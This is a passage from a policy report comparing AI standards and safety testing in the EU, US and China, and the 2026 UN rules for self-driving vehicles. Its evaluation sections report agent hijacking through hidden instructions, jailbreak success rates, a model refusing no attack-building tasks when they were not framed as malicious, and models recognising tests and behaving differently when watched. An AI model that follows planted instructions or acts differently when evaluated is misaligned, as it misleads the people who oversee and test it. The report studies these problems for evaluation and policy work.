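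A risk process built on the employer's own objectives allows this decision. It doesn't require it, because another employer could make equal treatment one of its objectives, follow the same steps and retrain the tool. ISO/IEC 42001 does tell organisations to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. But the organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept, so both employers could have an orderly process and a clean audit. (Either could still lose a discrimination case, since following a management standard is no defence to breaking the law.)

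The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, and an employer that builds one for its own use has the duties of a provider. Its assessment would have to start with the harm to applicants, which is that an extra three in every 100 qualified women lose a fair chance of a job. Article 9 requires the employer to reduce such a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The JRC expects standards to require test evidence that the remedy worked. Saving €50,000 would not be a good enough reason to leave the tool unchanged.

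Even so, the Act doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. If retraining cut the gap from three points to one, and closing the rest made the tool worse at recognising qualified people of both sexes, somebody would have to decide whether one point was acceptable. The draft European standard on risk management includes methods for judging whether a company has reached an acceptable level of risk, but the JRC doubts that general standards can set a threshold for every type of system.

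The example also raises two technical problems. With only 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the test, a measured gap of three points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 0.6 points in the women's favour to 6.6 points against them, so the employer could not be confident that the tool treated women worse. With 10,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 4.1 points against women. It is also hard to establish who is "qualified". If the employer relies on the judgements of past managers who undervalued women, the test will leave out some qualified women. Better methods can reduce both problems, but they can't determine how many wrongful rejections of qualified women are acceptable.

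### The first European standard and the unfinished ones

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission formally asked for standards in May 2023, covering ten subjects from risk management to cybersecurity, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. Danish Standards, which provides the committee's secretariat, still expected a series of AI standards in early 2025, according to its slides from 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission was calling them "long-overdue" by late 2025.

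A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version of the standard.

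The shortcut did not help EN 18286, the draft standard for quality management systems that it was most urgently meant for. When the enquiry closed in January 2026, too few national bodies had voted in favour, both by number and when weighted by population. National bodies and others sent in 1,288 comments. The revised draft passed a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh's standards catalogue, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Commission gave it legal effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records.

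EN 18286 takes the place that ISO/IEC 42001 might have had, and the two are not far apart in practice. BSI says companies that already use the ISO standard can map their existing management system onto the Act's obligations. But EN 18286 is a process standard. It would help the employer in the example to organise its checks, while most of the detail on risk, data and bias belongs in other documents, which looked like this in February 2026:

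| Draft | Subject | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **prEN 18228** | Risk management, including risks to fundamental rights | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| **prEN 18229-1** | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| **prEN 18229-2** | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| **prEN 18283** | Bias | Under revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
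| **prEN 18284** | Quality and governance of datasets | Under revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| **prEN ISO/IEC 24970** | Event logging, with SC 42 | In public enquiry |

A later fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the count overstates progress. Work on risk management is still unfinished. The Commission's request also left out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so tests for frontier models have developed separately.

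### Why the standards are late

EU legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the Act's main high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Several things other than disputes over fundamental rights delayed the standards, so the delay doesn't by itself show that differences in values can hold up a standard even among countries that share a charter of rights.

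Covering fundamental rights did make the European standards harder to write. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded that including rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Rights also added work indirectly, because JTC 21 declined to work with ISO/IEC on risk and trustworthiness and so took on more of the drafting itself. The JRC warns that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time.

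But if arguments about rights were the main cause, the drafts that involve rights least should have moved fastest. In early 2026 the draft on accuracy and robustness, which involves rights less directly, was slightly behind the one on transparency and human oversight. The comparison is imperfect because an inaccurate system can also violate rights. The logging standard was further ahead than either, but that could be because logging is less controversial or because SC 42 was leading the work on it.

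Immature methods and the breadth of the task probably account for more of the delay. JTC 21 has to write rules that suit a hiring tool, a medical device and a border control system. The JRC found that committee members often struggled even to agree on the scope of new projects. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems mainly with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. They didn't list fundamental rights among the main problems. But a disagreement about values can look like one about detail, as when a company opposes a precise limit on bias by asking for flexibility.

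The volume of work mattered too. Somebody has to propose an answer to every comment, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London just for disputed answers on EN 18286. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses, which have fewer people to send, told a Commission evaluation that the length and cost of the process were among their main difficulties.

There is better evidence that industry influence threatens the content of the standards than that it delays them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google of pushing for permissive standards. According to Euronews (2025), the investigation found that corporate interests supplied 56 per cent of the AI experts in the French standards body, 50 per cent in the British and 58 per cent in the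 Dutch. A company that dislikes the AI Act may welcome late standards, but one that has to comply with it usually wants them early because they provide legal certainty.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. Its figure comes from a 2025 survey that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. If all 49 who didn't answer worked for industry, the other groups' share could be as low as 38 per cent. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants such consultants to name their clients.

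A firmer conclusion isn't possible because the standards bodies keep their working documents confidential and participants agree not to reveal who said what. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it doesn't hold the experts' affiliations. Outsiders therefore can't count how many of the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 were about rights. On 27 November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, the Act's focus on individual rights is a better explanation for Europe wanting its own standards than for their long delay.

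### Whether standards bodies should make value choices

Even the choice of a test for bias can depend on values. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist all the qualified applicants and nobody else, so it would select 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. It would pass a test that compared shortlisting rates among qualified men and women, but fail one that compared the rates among all applicants. To pass the second test, the employer would have to reject some qualified men or shortlist some unqualified women, and engineers cannot settle which test is fairer by doing more research.

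The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that decisions like this do not belong in a standards committee. The EU's system for product rules assumes that elected institutions make the political choices and leave only "purely technical" ones to standards bodies, but the institute argues that in practice the AI Act hands over political decisions too. When the European Ombudsman opened the inquiry, she similarly wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices". The EESC, the committee through which employers, unions and other groups advise the EU, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too much discrimination in hiring, but they can't remove a committee whose members they can't identify.

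The Commission responds that the committee doesn't make the final decision. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, and the Commission can refuse to cite the standards it produces. The European Parliament or a member state can object even after the Commission has cited them. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although in February 2026 it had no plans to. The Commission also says that more rights groups take part than in other product safety work, and that applying its strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that know most about building AI.

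These safeguards protect against a standard that plainly contradicts the law. They protect less where the law sets no rule, such as on whether a gap of one point or three is acceptable. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, and a threshold for bias can easily pass as technical content.

Taking value questions away from standards bodies could leave them to companies rather than return them to parliaments. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, and that a product with the EU's CE mark could still discriminate. If a standard only requires a company to choose a threshold and record its reasons, the company makes the value choice, at least until a regulator or court disagrees. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a separate benchmarking institute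 could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Alternatively, legislators or the Commission could set the acceptable gap, and the standards body could specify how to measure it, including the sample size.

Dividing the work in that way could also make international agreement easier. Early in 2026, SC 42's members were voting on a project about bias in healthcare AI, which covers models that are less accurate for certain groups or put them at an unfair disadvantage. The project summary doesn't list the groups and notes only that some jurisdictions call them "protected classes". A method for comparing error rates works the same way whichever groups a country protects, so American, Chinese and European bodies could agree on one. A company could then run one test for all three markets, even if it had to meet a different limit in each.

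## How American, Chinese and European authorities test AI models for safety

American, Chinese and European tests differ a good deal, which makes it harder to agree on a common test method with separate national limits. Chinese companies mainly check whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, mainly measures what a model can do and how easily somebody could misuse it. In the EU, developers of the largest models have to assess a short list of severe risks and show the European Commission how they did it.

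### The Chinese question banks

The Chinese procedure dates from February 2024, when the standards committee TC260 published its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), often called TC260-003. A company that has to register a generative AI service first tests it or hires an outside firm to do so. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and contains nearly the same tests. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

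Both documents list the same 31 risks. They class eight as violations of "socialist core values". Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and updates them every month. Its staff check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions chosen at random, and the company also uses software to check a sample. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

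Another test checks which questions the model refuses. The company writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid Chinese politics altogether. Testers draw 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

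Values affect how answers in the Chinese test are marked. An answer fails if it harms the national image or undermines national unity, which an American or European tester would have no reason to penalize. But the test is less political than its "socialist core values" heading suggests. That heading also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which other governments restrict too, and the test requires at least 400 questions under it, compared with at least 450 on discrimination.

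Similar judgements affect the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. Translators at Georgetown's CSET point out in *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that a draft companion standard treated criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety matter.

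The pass marks have a technical weakness, because a model can fail every sampled question on one subject and still pass. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism. A sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that fails all 25 but passes everything else scores 97.5 per cent. The refusal test might not catch it either. If 20 of the 500 questions concern terrorism, about 12 will be among the 300 drawn, and a model that answers all 12 but refuses the rest still has a refusal rate of 96 per cent. An average may be good enough for offensive remarks, but it is a poor safeguard against a rare answer that could help someone kill thousands of people.

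### What CAISI measures

CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. It has also published evaluations of Chinese models, as the 2025 Action Plan told it to. (The centre's name has changed again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

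NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. Another test covered jailbreaking, which uses prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

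CAISI also asked the models what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive questions". DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In November 2025, CAISI tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

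This test is similar in form to the Chinese one. Testers in both countries ask a set of political questions and count the answers that match a list, but an answer that one government wants can count against the model in the other country. Evidence could in principle settle disputes about facts, such as whether an event took place, but some of the governments' talking points are opinions, which evidence can't settle.

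Rivalry affected the DeepSeek evaluation too. CAISI compared prices and counted downloads, neither of which shows whether a model is safe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreaking result may still be sound, but a Chinese official has reason to distrust a safety test that Lutnick presents as a victory over a competitor.

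CAISI's assessments of three Chinese models between May and July 2026 did not test for political narratives. CAISI carried out the last one, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one of them, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript software with a known flaw and tries to build an attack on it. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running the attacker's own code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

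The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These results don't depend on anybody's political views. Testers record whether the attacker's code runs, so a tester in Beijing who used the same model and settings should get much the same result as one in London. Values matter later, when a government decides how capable a model can be before its release becomes too risky.

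### The European Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first identifies the severe risks its model might pose. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer then tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and compares the result with risk levels it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It normally also needs independent evaluators,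 unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified.

The first three risks on the European list also appear in Chinese and American documents. "Harmful manipulation" leaves more room for differences in values, because people disagree about when persuasion becomes harmful. The code also calls for developers to consider risks to fundamental rights.

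The code doesn't set a common pass mark, so two developers could measure the same ability but set different pass marks. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 have the same problem. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning, so developers don't have complete control over the choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

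| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The company, or a firm it hires | CAISI, sometimes with Britain | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| **What counts as a bad result** | An answer containing any of 31 risks | No general pass mark; comparison with other models | A risk above the level the developer set in advance |
| **Where values enter** | Political and moral rules for answers | Tests of Communist Party narratives in 2025 | Manipulation, fundamental rights and acceptable risk |
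| **What happens next** | The result supports registration | CAISI publishes the result or shares it with the developer | The developer reduces the risk or doesn't release the model |

### Forbidden content and added capability

The 31 risks in the Chinese standard do not include help with making a chemical or biological weapon. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that could create such weapons, write malware, deceive people or copy itself, but it included no test for these abilities. That passage was in a chapter of general provisions, which the 2025 national standard lacks. A recipe for a nerve agent would probably still fail the Chinese test as illegal content or as a danger to people's health. Testers would judge the recipe by its content, without assessing whether it made an attack easier.

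American officials and companies more often try to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A simple study might give 100 people with little training a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half would use the internet and the model, and the other half only the internet. If 25 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

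The two methods can give opposite results. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from an old textbook fails a content test, though the fact may already be available in a library. Another model might answer a series of innocent-looking questions about why an experiment keeps failing. Each answer would pass the content test, but together they could provide the help that an untrained attacker most needs.

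The contrast between the countries is less sharp in CAISI's published work. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with sensitive biology questions and found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy". A confident but useless answer would have counted against the model, so in this respect the American test was closer to Chinese tests than to an uplift study.

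On 24 November 2026, NIST published draft guidance on measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is taking comments until February 2027, so the United States doesn't yet have a settled method of its own to offer other countries.

### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese researchers have also moved towards measuring capability. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. For each danger it proposes a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

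The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. They thought they would need to study in more detail how an attack might happen before they could say more. American and British evaluators have had the same difficulty.

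This framework narrows the gap in testing methods but not in legal requirements. Its use is voluntary, and companies still use the older question banks to support their registration. It may influence later rules, since the laboratory that developed it also helped draft TC260-003. TC260's own safety framework, which also covers loss of control, isn't binding either.

Some Chinese companies have gone further than the national standard requires. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, joined the safety pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the model's weights, the files that let others run and alter it, for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It also published the model's score on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two Western governments were also using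 this cyber test by then, without any agreement between the countries.

### Which models need testing

Governments also disagree about which models to examine. The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Engineers often estimate a model's total by multiplying its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters takes an estimated 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion pieces of text, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it.

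Any developer, in any country, can work out in advance whether a model exceeds the EU's computing-power threshold. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can make a smaller model more capable than an older, larger one. The EU therefore lets the Commission apply the same rule to models below the threshold, and lets developers argue that a model above it is not dangerous.

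The American order of June 2026 designates models by their cyber capability, which is closer to what officials worry about. But the designation process is classified, so a foreign company can't calculate whether its model would be a "covered frontier model". Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the government's early access beyond identifying such models. The order also gives NIST only a consultative role. CAISI has its own testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it is unclear whether these will be connected to the new process.

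China's registration rule depends on a service's influence over the public, so it uses neither measure. Different values explain much of why China differs. The American and European thresholds differ more because of secrecy and uncertainty about what makes a model dangerous than because of values.

### Why test results are hard to compare

Even a test with no political content can give different results depending on how testers run it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Its joint report with Britain, about two weeks later, gave the model 24 per cent. The testers may have used different settings. The difference is small, but it would matter to a company if a legal limit lay between the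 two scores.

The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it chose them to get a particular result. But some of the tests are private, which keeps developers from training models on the answers but also prevents DeepSeek from checking CAISI's work.

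CAISI combines many tests into one score using a method from school examinations. It gives each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's chance of success. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics, so a regulator who cared only about hacking would need a different score.

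Refusal rates can also be misleading. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks and didn't describe them as malicious, it refused none. A test that only counted refusals of openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was. Users who download a model's weights can also remove its refusals, so refusal tests are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with it.

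Some models also recognise when they are being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, finds that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of test questions as tests, and gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Its measured failure rate would be 4.8 per cent, low enough to pass the Chinese test, but it could fail 20 per cent of the time with real users. The report also warns that good results before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards.

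Finally, nobody has agreed on how much capability is dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. CAISI and its British partner concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. More attempts and a more realistic simulation would reduce the uncertainty, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of success.

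These are technical obstacles to a common standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* stated in early 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Until they are established, even governments with identical values would have trouble writing a precise legal limit. They could more easily agree on what a test report should include, such as the prompt, the tools, the language, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

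### Joint tests by national AI institutes

Since November 2024, a group of governments has been trying to develop shared methods for testing the safety of AI models. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

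American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI models that marked the answers varied in the same way, and people had to check the marking. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, recommends clearer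 instructions for human markers and translations that take account of local culture.

In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were so new, the participants focused on problems with the tests rather than on ranking the models. The United States is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises.

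The United States still takes part in the network. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 and reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. In its account of that work, NIST also uses the phrase "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members' values are fairly similar, and most of the problems they reported were about translation, marking and test settings. This is good evidence that technical difficulties would remain even if differences in values disappeared.

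Rivalry better explains why there is no comparable exercise with China. A Chinese institute could run the same cyber tests, and China's Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026 that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. But the two sides don't have equal access to each other's models. CAISI can download Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and run them on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of the leading American models, it used non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. To do the same, a Chinese tester would need the cooperation of the American developers and probably the consent of the US government.

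## The 2026 global regulation on self-driving vehicles

The United States, China and the EU have no joint programme for testing frontier models, but they have written safety rules together for another kind of AI. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Officials from all three powers led the drafting, together with officials from Britain, Canada and Japan.

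The rules apply to automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, including steering, braking and signalling. They do not cover systems that only assist a human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that some automated systems may ask a person in the vehicle to take over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. Others must operate without a person available to take over.

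### Eleven years of drafting

The forum dates from 1952 and meets three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Much of its work concerns ordinary parts such as brakes, lights and tyres. It began a programme on automated driving in 2015 and set up a working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) in June 2018. A framework document followed in 2019. One group of experts then worked on what an automated system should be able to do, and another on how to check that it could.

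The first result, UN Regulation 157 from 2021, covered only limited motorway driving, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains. The EU wrote its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, before there was a global text. These required manufacturers to run a safety management system and to document that their vehicles were free of unreasonable safety risks (EUR-Lex). The later global rules have much the same core requirements, so the EU had little to give up by accepting them.

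A single drafting group eventually took over, with six co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, Britain and the United States. It held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the two years before the vote, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online archive of the forum's papers. GRVA adopted the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to the full forum for a vote in June.

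China's industry ministry says China led the drafting of the regulation's core content and submitted dozens of technical proposals, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The session reports confirm that China was a co-chair, but not that it did more than the other five co-chairs. GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, called China's role "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Kerry heard similar accounts of Chinese participants in other standards bodies.

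### What a manufacturer has to show

The regulation requires an automated driving system to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free of unreasonable risk, obey local traffic rules and not cause collisions. The regulation sets few numerical thresholds. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, argues that its system is safe and monitors its vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

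The manufacturer first describes the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the types of road, the speeds and the weather. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the vehicles are taken out of service. Internal and independent auditors check these procedures periodically, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley.

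The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than a track, but its results are only as accurate as the simulation model, so the manufacturer has to show that the results are credible.

All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. One claim might be that the vehicle will stop for a child who runs out from between parked cars. The manufacturer could support it with thousands of simulations, a few hundred track runs with a dummy, and records of similar incidents on public roads. Officials can question the argument, ask for a demonstration or order more tests.

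Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer monitors them and reports dangerous events to the authorities. Each vehicle also records safety data, including images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event (GlobalAutoRegs).

### How good is a careful driver?

The comparison with a human driver is easy to accept but hard to test. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million kilometres. A company's vehicles would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash before it could be 95 per cent confident that they were at least as safe. Few companies could drive that far before launch, so regulators have to rely partly on simulation and on the quality of the safety case.

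Countries also differ in how safely people drive. Under draft guidance from July 2026, the careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers explain how they apply it, allowing for "national specificities". No single method is presumed to be better (GlobalAutoRegs). Suppose careful drivers have an injury crash every 2 million kilometres in one country and every million in another. A self-driving system that has one every 1.5 million kilometres would fail in the first country and pass in the second, although both apply the same rule.

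American consumer advocates and carmakers criticised the benchmark before the vote. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, told the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, said nobody can currently quantify the benchmark. The Alliance also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other road users behave unpredictably.

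The governments therefore agreed on what evidence to demand, but not on exactly how much risk to accept. The ISO management standard and the European code for frontier models leave a similar gap. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, said the rules were "not a compromise on safety", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. He may be right about the duties on manufacturers, which are extensive, but whether they make vehicles equally safe everywhere depends on how strictly each authority judges a safety case.

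### Type approval and self-certification

The six co-chairs also faced an old disagreement over who checks that a vehicle meets safety standards. The EU requires type approval before a vehicle goes on sale. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects and enforces the rules once they are on the road. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that a company can work out for itself whether it complies.

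The disagreement over whether to approve vehicles before sale or check them afterwards is mainly about method. A government can care a great deal about road deaths and still prefer to check afterwards. But the two systems are hard to connect, because an agency that issues no approvals has nothing for a foreign authority to recognise.

WP.29 has two treaties that reflect this division. The first, from 1958, is based on type approval and lets members recognise one another's approvals. The second, from 1998, lets countries with different systems develop common technical requirements without that recognition. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second, while the EU, Japan and Britain belong to both. Australia is an exception. It belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It can do this because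 the approval and recognition clauses apply to members that choose to use type approval, according to the revised treaty text in a European Commission proposal (2015).

The drafters wrote one set of technical requirements for both treaties. The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, also explains how to apply for approval and what the approval authority must do. The drafters worded the version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation 26, to avoid assuming that such an authority exists. In May 2026 they were still replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" in one of its paragraphs (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*).

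| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Text adopted** | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
| **Voting rule** | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| **Vote on 24 June 2026** | Unanimous; more than half of the 62 parties took part | 12 parties named in favour; 3 abstained |
| **Recognition of approvals** | Yes, between members that use type approval | No |
| **What happens next** | In force after six months unless too many parties object | Each party decides how far to put it into national law |

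The session report on the second vote lists 12 parties in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. CTV News puts the number at 13. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Because the 1998 agreement requires consensus, an objection from the United States, China or the EU would have stopped the text. None of them objected. Russia didn't object either, although most of the others in favour were supporting Ukraine in its war with Russia.

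### Approval in one country and sale in another

Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could get a vehicle approved in Germany and sell it in Japan without a second approval. Japanese officials would then rely on German officials' judgement of a long safety case, which requires more trust than accepting a measurement of headlight brightness. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether a passage giving certain powers to approval authorities also applied to the authority receiving an approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

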